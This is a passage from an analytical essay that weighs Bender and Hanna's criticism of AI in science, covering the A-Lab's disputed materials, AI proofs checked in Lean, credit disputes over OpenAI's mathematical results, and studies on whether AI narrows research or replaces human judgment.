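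It is also doubtful that the 41 materials were new. The A-Lab identifies a product by shining X-rays on the powder and comparing the resulting diffraction pattern with the expected one. In 2024 a group led by the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the matches were poor. In many other cases, the software had modelled different metal atoms in separate, orderly positions, when a known compound with the same atoms mixed at random was a more likely explanation. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a skilled person could analyse the patterns better, but defended the A-Lab as a demonstration of what a laboratory can do by itself.

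The robots seem to have handled the powders well enough, but the automated interpretation of the results was weak, and human experts had to catch the problem. By Bender's own rule, neither GNoME nor the A-Lab is evidence about LLMs. But a laboratory run by an LLM will also need a reliable way to tell whether an experiment worked.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can check a proof by computer, regardless of who or what wrote it or how convincing it sounds. In a proof checker such as Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. In their introduction, Binz and colleagues quote the mathematician Terence Tao's 2023 prediction that AI would be a trustworthy co-author by 2026 if people combined it with tools like these.

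A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by the usual method takes about *n*³ steps. Over several decades, researchers reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's November 2026 claim to have proved with AI that it is exactly 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, an exponent of 9/4 would reduce a trillion steps to a billion, ignoring constant factors.

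One part of the result is a faster method, which outside researchers have since proved again. The other part is a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. Testing cannot establish this, because the claim includes methods that nobody has thought of. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean.

Results like this are hard to reconcile with Bender's remark that an LLM is right only by chance. If each step of a 1,000-step proof had a 99 percent chance of being correct, the whole proof would have about a 0.004 percent chance. Bender might attribute the reliability to the checker, since AI systems can retry the steps it rejects. The checker does explain some of it, but it can only reject bad proofs, so the AI system still has to find a good one.

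Proof checkers have also found human mistakes. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The human proof that classifies them runs to about 15,000 pages, so hardly anyone could claim to have checked it all. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. AI made an existing result more trustworthy in this case, contrary to what a critic of unreliable chatbots would expect.

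A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. If a conjecture concerns every even number above 2, and the formal version accidentally covers only those below a million, a correct proof of that version wouldn't settle the conjecture. Checking the statement is usually far quicker than reading the proof, but it requires an expert.

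Not every AI proof comes in this form. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42 percent had a complete Lean proof, which left more than 200 for people to check by reading. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, reports that the company had already found expert "shepherds" to complete the work for its next three results later that month.

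### The dispute over credit

Bender and Hanna's response to AI mathematics has focused on credit for earlier work. In *Working 9 to Hype*, an August episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a Scientific American report on ten earlier results from OpenAI. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, accused the company of "running roughshod over the work of others" and said this pointed to research misconduct. As Bender summarised the complaint, OpenAI had said nobody had made progress on the problems for a decade, but its solutions combined recent work by people it did not cite.

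That is a serious complaint, but it doesn't show that the proofs are wrong, and Bender herself called them "the actual solutions". It matters when a company says that its AI solved a problem nobody could make progress on, because that is a claim about the AI's ability as well as the mathematics. Lean can be used to check the theorem, but not to find out where the ideas came from. If the crucial ones were in recent papers, the result is weaker evidence that AI can replace the people who wrote them.

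Bender recommended the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics as a counterpoint. Its authors released it on 2 June 2026, a date given in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*. The blog post *End of Civilization News* welcomes it as an attempt to identify new threats to the intellectual culture of mathematicians. Thousands of them have signed it. It reserves credit for people, whereas OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as an author, as Quanta Magazine (November 2026) reports in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

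A bigger dispute followed in September over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI proved that in three dimensions their solutions can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that they break down. This was one of the Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. It used about 10,000 agents, spent millions of dollars and announced the proof a week later.

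Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had already solved several closely related problems with help from AI models, including OpenAI's. The notes to Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) list Buckmaster's public statement as "OpenAI trying to take credit for his work". That description goes further than Buckmaster, who had asked whether OpenAI's model had used his work in Codex, the company's coding tool, but did not accuse anyone. OpenAI replied that his prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its system, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. It also said it would not claim the prize money.

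Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on an unusual strategy devised by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. People supplied the central idea, as Bender and Hanna would expect, but OpenAI's agents turned it into a finished proof in about a week, which neither of them gave readers any reason to expect.

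Some objections concern more than credit. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) imagines G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of strange new identities. He still wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better.

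### Where checking is cheap

The effort needed to check results varies far more between fields than the PNAS exchange suggests. Checking is easiest in mathematics, where a program can verify a proof once someone has stated the theorem properly. Results in much of computer science are nearly as easy to check. AI research is a little harder to check because a high score in a small experiment may not carry over to full-scale models, as Anthropic found.

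Data analysis is harder to check, though institutions can make it easier. Kapoor and Narayanan note that prediction contests avoid much of the leakage problem because an independent party prepares the data and keeps the test set hidden until the end. AlphaFold demonstrated its accuracy in such a contest. Funders could pay for more of these contests, and AI-generated analyses would be a good place to start because nobody has time to examine the code behind each one.

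No contest can replace laboratory work in finding out what a new compound does or whether a drug helps. Somebody has to make the substance and measure it, and the A-Lab's experience suggests that the measurement needs expert attention too. For these fields, Bender's group were right to worry about how much work checking takes, and better LLMs may only add to the experiments waiting to be done. Even the Navier–Stokes proof settles only what the equations allow, and experiments are still needed to show how well the equations describe a real fluid under such extreme conditions.

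## Whether more results mean more understanding, and whether human judgment can be replaced

Bender and Hanna would object to automating science even if every result from an AI system were correct. In a line Walters quotes in his review, they write that AI boosters think science is "only about ideas, rather than communities of practice". He also mentions Bender and Hanna's use of Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* that spends millions of years working out that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, although nobody knows what the question was.

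### Science as a community of practice

*Automating science* (2026), an essay by a researcher at a French biophysics centre, explains more fully what such a community does. Books hold only part of what chemists know. The rest is skill they learn by working beside experienced chemists, and if all the chemists died, nobody could make sense of the books. Scientists also spend much of their time on maintenance, which means training newcomers and reworking old theories so that other people can use them. A modern mechanics textbook covers the same theory as Newton's *Principia* but looks very different because generations of teachers and physicists have improved the notation and presentation.

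Bender and Hanna also argue that it matters who the scientists are. They say that imagined AI science tools embody the "view from nowhere", the idea that knowledge can be free of any knower's standpoint. Their example is controlled burning. Indigenous communities have long known that people need to burn some forest and undergrowth to control wildfires and keep the local ecology healthy, but Western ecologists have only begun to learn this. Software trained on those ecologists' papers would presumably have missed it too. Bender and Hanna would rather build "diverse communities of knowers".

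The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies in *"The AI Con" Con* that objective facts are useful however people come by them. For most of history, people would have been better off if someone had told them that germs cause disease. This is true, but Bender and Hanna can accept it. In their own example, there is a fact about what fire does to a forest, and Indigenous communities had it right. Who noticed the fact and whether ecologists listened depended on standpoint. Read this way, the argument is about which questions people think to ask. It is also less damaging to LLMs than the book suggests, because an LLM trains on far more kinds of writing than any ecologist reads. That writing may include accounts of Indigenous burning, though an LLM cannot learn what nobody wrote down.

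Much of this argument comes from Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, which *Nature* published a month before the two appeared on Bender and Hanna's podcast. They read scientists' proposals for using AI and found four visions of what it could be:

- An Oracle reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, as Google's AI co-scientist does.
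- A Surrogate supplies data that are hard to collect, such as silicon samples in place of people's answers.
- A Quant analyses datasets too large or complex for people.
- An Arbiter reviews papers and predicts which findings will replicate.

All four are meant to overcome some human limit, such as lack of time or bias. Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists who trust these tools as partners will think they understand more than they do. A researcher whose model predicts something with 97 percent accuracy may believe she knows why it happens (the "illusion of explanatory depth"). Researchers in a field may believe they are testing every possible hypothesis when they are testing only those that suit AI (the "illusion of exploratory breadth"). Scientists may also believe that a tool has no standpoint, or represents everyone's, when it reflects its developers and training data (the "illusion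 of objectivity").

They call the narrowing of science to questions and methods that suit AI a "monoculture of knowing". Growing a single crop is efficient, but one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Social science has already narrowed slightly in this way. When online studies became popular, researchers relied more on questionnaires, because they are easy to put online, and less on watching what people do.

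Messeri gave a newer example in *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a public discussion held by Data & Society. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to share with another, and psychologists use the result as a measure of generosity. LLMs play it much as people do, which some researchers take as a sign that they can replace human subjects. Messeri points out that psychologists had spent decades reducing the human subject to someone who clicks on a screen, so an LLM that matches this subject matches very little of a person. This is a good criticism, though it applies equally to the psychologists' experiments.

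### Does AI narrow research?

Bender and Hanna warn that AI's "allure and prestige" may narrow fields to the questions its tools can approach. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this would count against any new way of doing things. Solar power, for instance, might crowd out other renewable energy, but that is a poor reason to oppose it. Messeri and Crockett concede that new tools are always prone to creating monocultures. They think AI is worse because scientists expect to use it for so many things and may treat it as a superhuman colleague, but it would take data to establish whether they are right.

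The largest study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Hao, Xu and colleagues, with the sociologist James Evans as a senior author. The team analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a small language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. It flagged about 311,000, or 0.75 percent, and its classifications agreed well with those of human experts on a sample.

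Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

To measure the range of topics, the team turned each title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a batch of *n* papers at points *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, they found the centre *c*, which is the average of the points, and then the distance to the farthest paper:

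knowledge extent = max ‖*p*ᵢ − *c*‖

The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to engage with one another's work. The team's best explanation is that AI research concentrates in areas with plentiful data, which leaves out questions such as how natural phenomena began.

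Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists may take up AI sooner, although the career advantage remained when the team compared people with similar early records. The 4.63 percent is a difference in distance between two sets of papers, not the share of topics that science has lost. If a chemist writes an AI paper on a popular subject in addition to her usual work, AI papers look narrow but chemistry covers as much ground as before. Chemistry narrows only if AI work displaces other work. The career rewards make that plausible, but the study doesn't measure it.

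Bender could also object to the category "AI" itself. The most common "AI" methods in the sample include support vector machines and principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. Results about these tools provide little evidence about LLMs.

The political scientist Henry Farrell makes the same caveat in *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, but expects LLMs to make the problem worse. Scientists who need jobs copy the kinds of papers that get past reviewers, and these become genres, which LLMs are very good at reproducing. His example is the survey experiment, in which political scientists vary the wording of a question and compare the answers. Journals favor these experiments, but he thinks most of them add little. A colleague of his has suggested that one academic with an AI coding tool could produce thousands of empirical papers a year.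 Farrell's explanation is convincing for careers that depend on publishing such papers. His further claim that LLMs are "remarkably poor" at useful novelty looks much weaker after the mathematical results of 2026.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) comes closest to testing the reply about new methods. It compares papers that use AI, papers that report other methods and papers that report none. In most fields, the share of papers on the five most popular topics was 20 percentage points higher for AI papers than for the rest, while the other two groups hardly differed. So AI papers cluster on popular topics more than papers that report other methods. But "other methods" covers many techniques, which together would span many topics even if each was used on only a few. A fairer test would compare AI with a single tool, such as gene sequencing in its early years.

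Evidence on science as a whole is more reassuring. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. They scored how much the vocabulary of two papers differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), and averaged the scores over many pairs. By this measure, diversity stayed flat in physics and mathematics after ChatGPT appeared. In computer science it kept falling at much the same rate as it had for years. Biomedical papers seemed to converge sharply after 2022, but mostly because journals had standardised their formats. Most of the decline disappeared when the team removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions.

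These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, whose AI papers were too small a share of the literature to shift the average across all papers. They also suggest a check on the *Nature* study, because abstracts that mention neural networks share some vocabulary whatever their subject, and this might account for part of the 4.63 percent.

AI papers may even be more original. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored over a million publications for creativity, defined as novelty combined with usefulness. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to score in the top tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools mostly did well by combining known ideas in unusual ways, while papers that adapted AI to a particular problem more often introduced new concepts. However, the team measured usefulness by citations, and AI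 papers attract about twice as many as others, so some of this advantage may come from AI being fashionable.

Older data may also be a poor guide to what stronger systems will do. Nearly all the papers in the *Nature* study used tools far weaker than those of late 2026. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two economic models by Gans in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. In these models, limited AI makes incremental work easier, so scientists do more of it. They turn to more novel research only when AI becomes capable enough.

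Together, the studies give Bender and Hanna fair support for the claim that AI papers cluster in popular areas, but little for the claim that science as a whole has narrowed. Bentham's Bulldog is right that any popular tool carries this risk, but the risk can still be real. Funders could respond by paying for work in areas where data are scarce, without abandoning AI.

### More papers and slower progress

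In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) describe a "production-progress paradox". The number of scientific papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, doubling about every 13 years, but they say progress has been constant or even slowing by every available measure. They compare AI companies and funders to planners who add lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay. They suggest that AI will probably widen the gap between production and progress, though perhaps not in every field.

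On 1 October 2026, arXiv, the preprint server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, it called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". The cap does not limit how many people submit, and submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

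If a field's literature doubles in two years, its number of experienced readers won't double too. Proponents would offer AI to do the reading. Messeri and Crockett predicted that one use of AI would create demand for the next: Surrogates and Quants would produce more papers, so scientists would need Oracles to summarise them and Arbiters to review them.

The paradox is still weaker evidence against AI than it first appears. Progress is much harder to measure than the number of papers, because someone must judge how much each discovery matters. The slowdown also began long before LLMs, so it isn't evidence of what they will do. And AI contributes more than thin papers. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is a major advance by any ordinary standard, though many leading mathematicians doubt that a series of such solutions would be good for their subject.

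### What people are still needed for

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, released a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that LLMs can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics. But they object to companies using these problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

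Solving problems used to be a good proxy for understanding. Someone who solved a famous problem had nearly always found a new method, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that AI will supply answers faster than anyone can do this work, and that students will lose problems they could have learned from. Gowers (2026), himself a medallist, gives an example of such learning in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but in the process he discovered that if you list the *n*th powers and repeatedly take the differences between neighbours, you eventually get the constant *n*!.

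More than 7,000 people signed within a week. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a sharp criticism from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but says universities have always rewarded people for producing papers. He argues that it would be strange to reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. His point also fits the production-progress paradox, which predates AI.

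When people say that science needs human judgment, they may mean that people must catch the errors, that people should choose the goals, or that science is shared human understanding. Different evidence or arguments would count against each claim.

Whether people must catch the errors is an empirical question, and the answer is changing. Human chemists caught the A-Lab's misreadings, but proof checkers now verify the steps of a proof better than people can. In other fields, researchers could plant mistakes in papers and see whether experts or AI systems find more of them. If the AI systems consistently found more, and adding an expert did not help, people would not be needed to catch errors in that kind of work.

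Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume for the sake of argument that AI is already more accurate than people. They still want human checks, because an AI that has been accurate so far might fail in a new area, and confirming its accuracy requires a check that doesn't rely entirely on the AI itself. Asking another company's model may not be enough. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding that the errors of leading models from four companies have correlations above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. If two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 percent of questions, but with a correlation of 0.8, both will be wrong on about 8 percent. That is a good reason to want a different kind of check, though it doesn't always have to be a human one.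 Lean can check a proof independently of the LLM that wrote it, and a laboratory measurement can independently test an LLM's claim.

The claim that people should choose the goals is a value judgment, so no benchmark score can refute it. Heidari and Mohseni compare choosing goals to voting. Even if an AI could predict an election perfectly, its prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens taking part. A critic could challenge the claim by showing that the people affected by research would, on reflection, rather delegate the choice, or that human control serves them badly by their own standards. The second objection already has some support. Heidari and Mohseni admit that scientists and funders choose most questions with little input from anyone else, and the *Nature* study suggests that career rewards may be drawing researchers towards subjects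 with plenty of data. Controlled burning is a better example here than in an argument about objectivity, because it shows what can happen when the people choosing the questions all have similar backgrounds.

The claim that science is shared human understanding is a definition. Collas (2026) quotes a well-known version by the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding". By this definition, AI cannot do science alone, whatever it discovers. No experiment could disprove that, but the definition would still be a bad one if it excluded things that everybody counts as science.

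Computer proofs are an obvious test of this definition. When Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem in the 1970s, a computer checked more cases than anyone could read, and mathematicians argued about whether this was really a proof. They came to accept it partly because people had designed the strategy and understood the program. In his response on Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, gives the classification of finite simple groups as another example, since no individual can fully absorb it. Heidari and Mohseni deal with such cases by requiring only that the community as a whole understands a result, with each member grasping a part. This makes the definition reasonable, but it doesn't establish what AI can achieve. Bender and Hanna cannot use it to show that AI will not cure cancer, because a cure could work without counting as science.

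The best reply to everyone who puts understanding first is that a cure or a proof has value before anyone fully understands it. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of how it works, and they still prescribe lithium without one. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and thinks mathematicians should welcome useful truths however they arrive. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, the economist Cowen (2026) expects that fewer economists will carry their subject's basic insights in their heads. He finds this disturbing but still expects enormous benefits for economics.

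Even OpenAI's matrix multiplication result fits the reply. A programmer could use the faster method without following the proof, and researchers who know that no method can have a lower exponent can stop looking for one.

*Automating science* instead disputes the premise that LLMs will bring cancer treatments sooner. Its author has seen no credible way for this to happen, since trials take time and oncologists have to trust the results. These are reasons to doubt that cures will come quickly, but not to refuse a cure that works.

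Heidari and Mohseni accept most of the reply. They would let doctors use a treatment that has passed clinical trials while researchers work out why it helps. In an emergency, they would let society skip the work of understanding altogether if it democratically chose to. They also admit that explaining results that already work takes money away from finding new ones. They still think explanations are worth funding, for practical as well as philosophical reasons. People who don't know why a treatment works will find it harder to predict when it will fail, or to fix it when it does.

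They propose that any paper reporting an AI-found result should carry a label stating whether any human can explain why the result holds. Researchers who later rely on an unexplained result would have to say so in their papers, and funders would pay first for explanations of the findings that would do the most harm if wrong. Journals could adopt the labels without agreement on what science is. The labels would also show how many unexplained results each field uses, which would measure "producing more but understanding less" more directly than the spread of topics or the number of papers.
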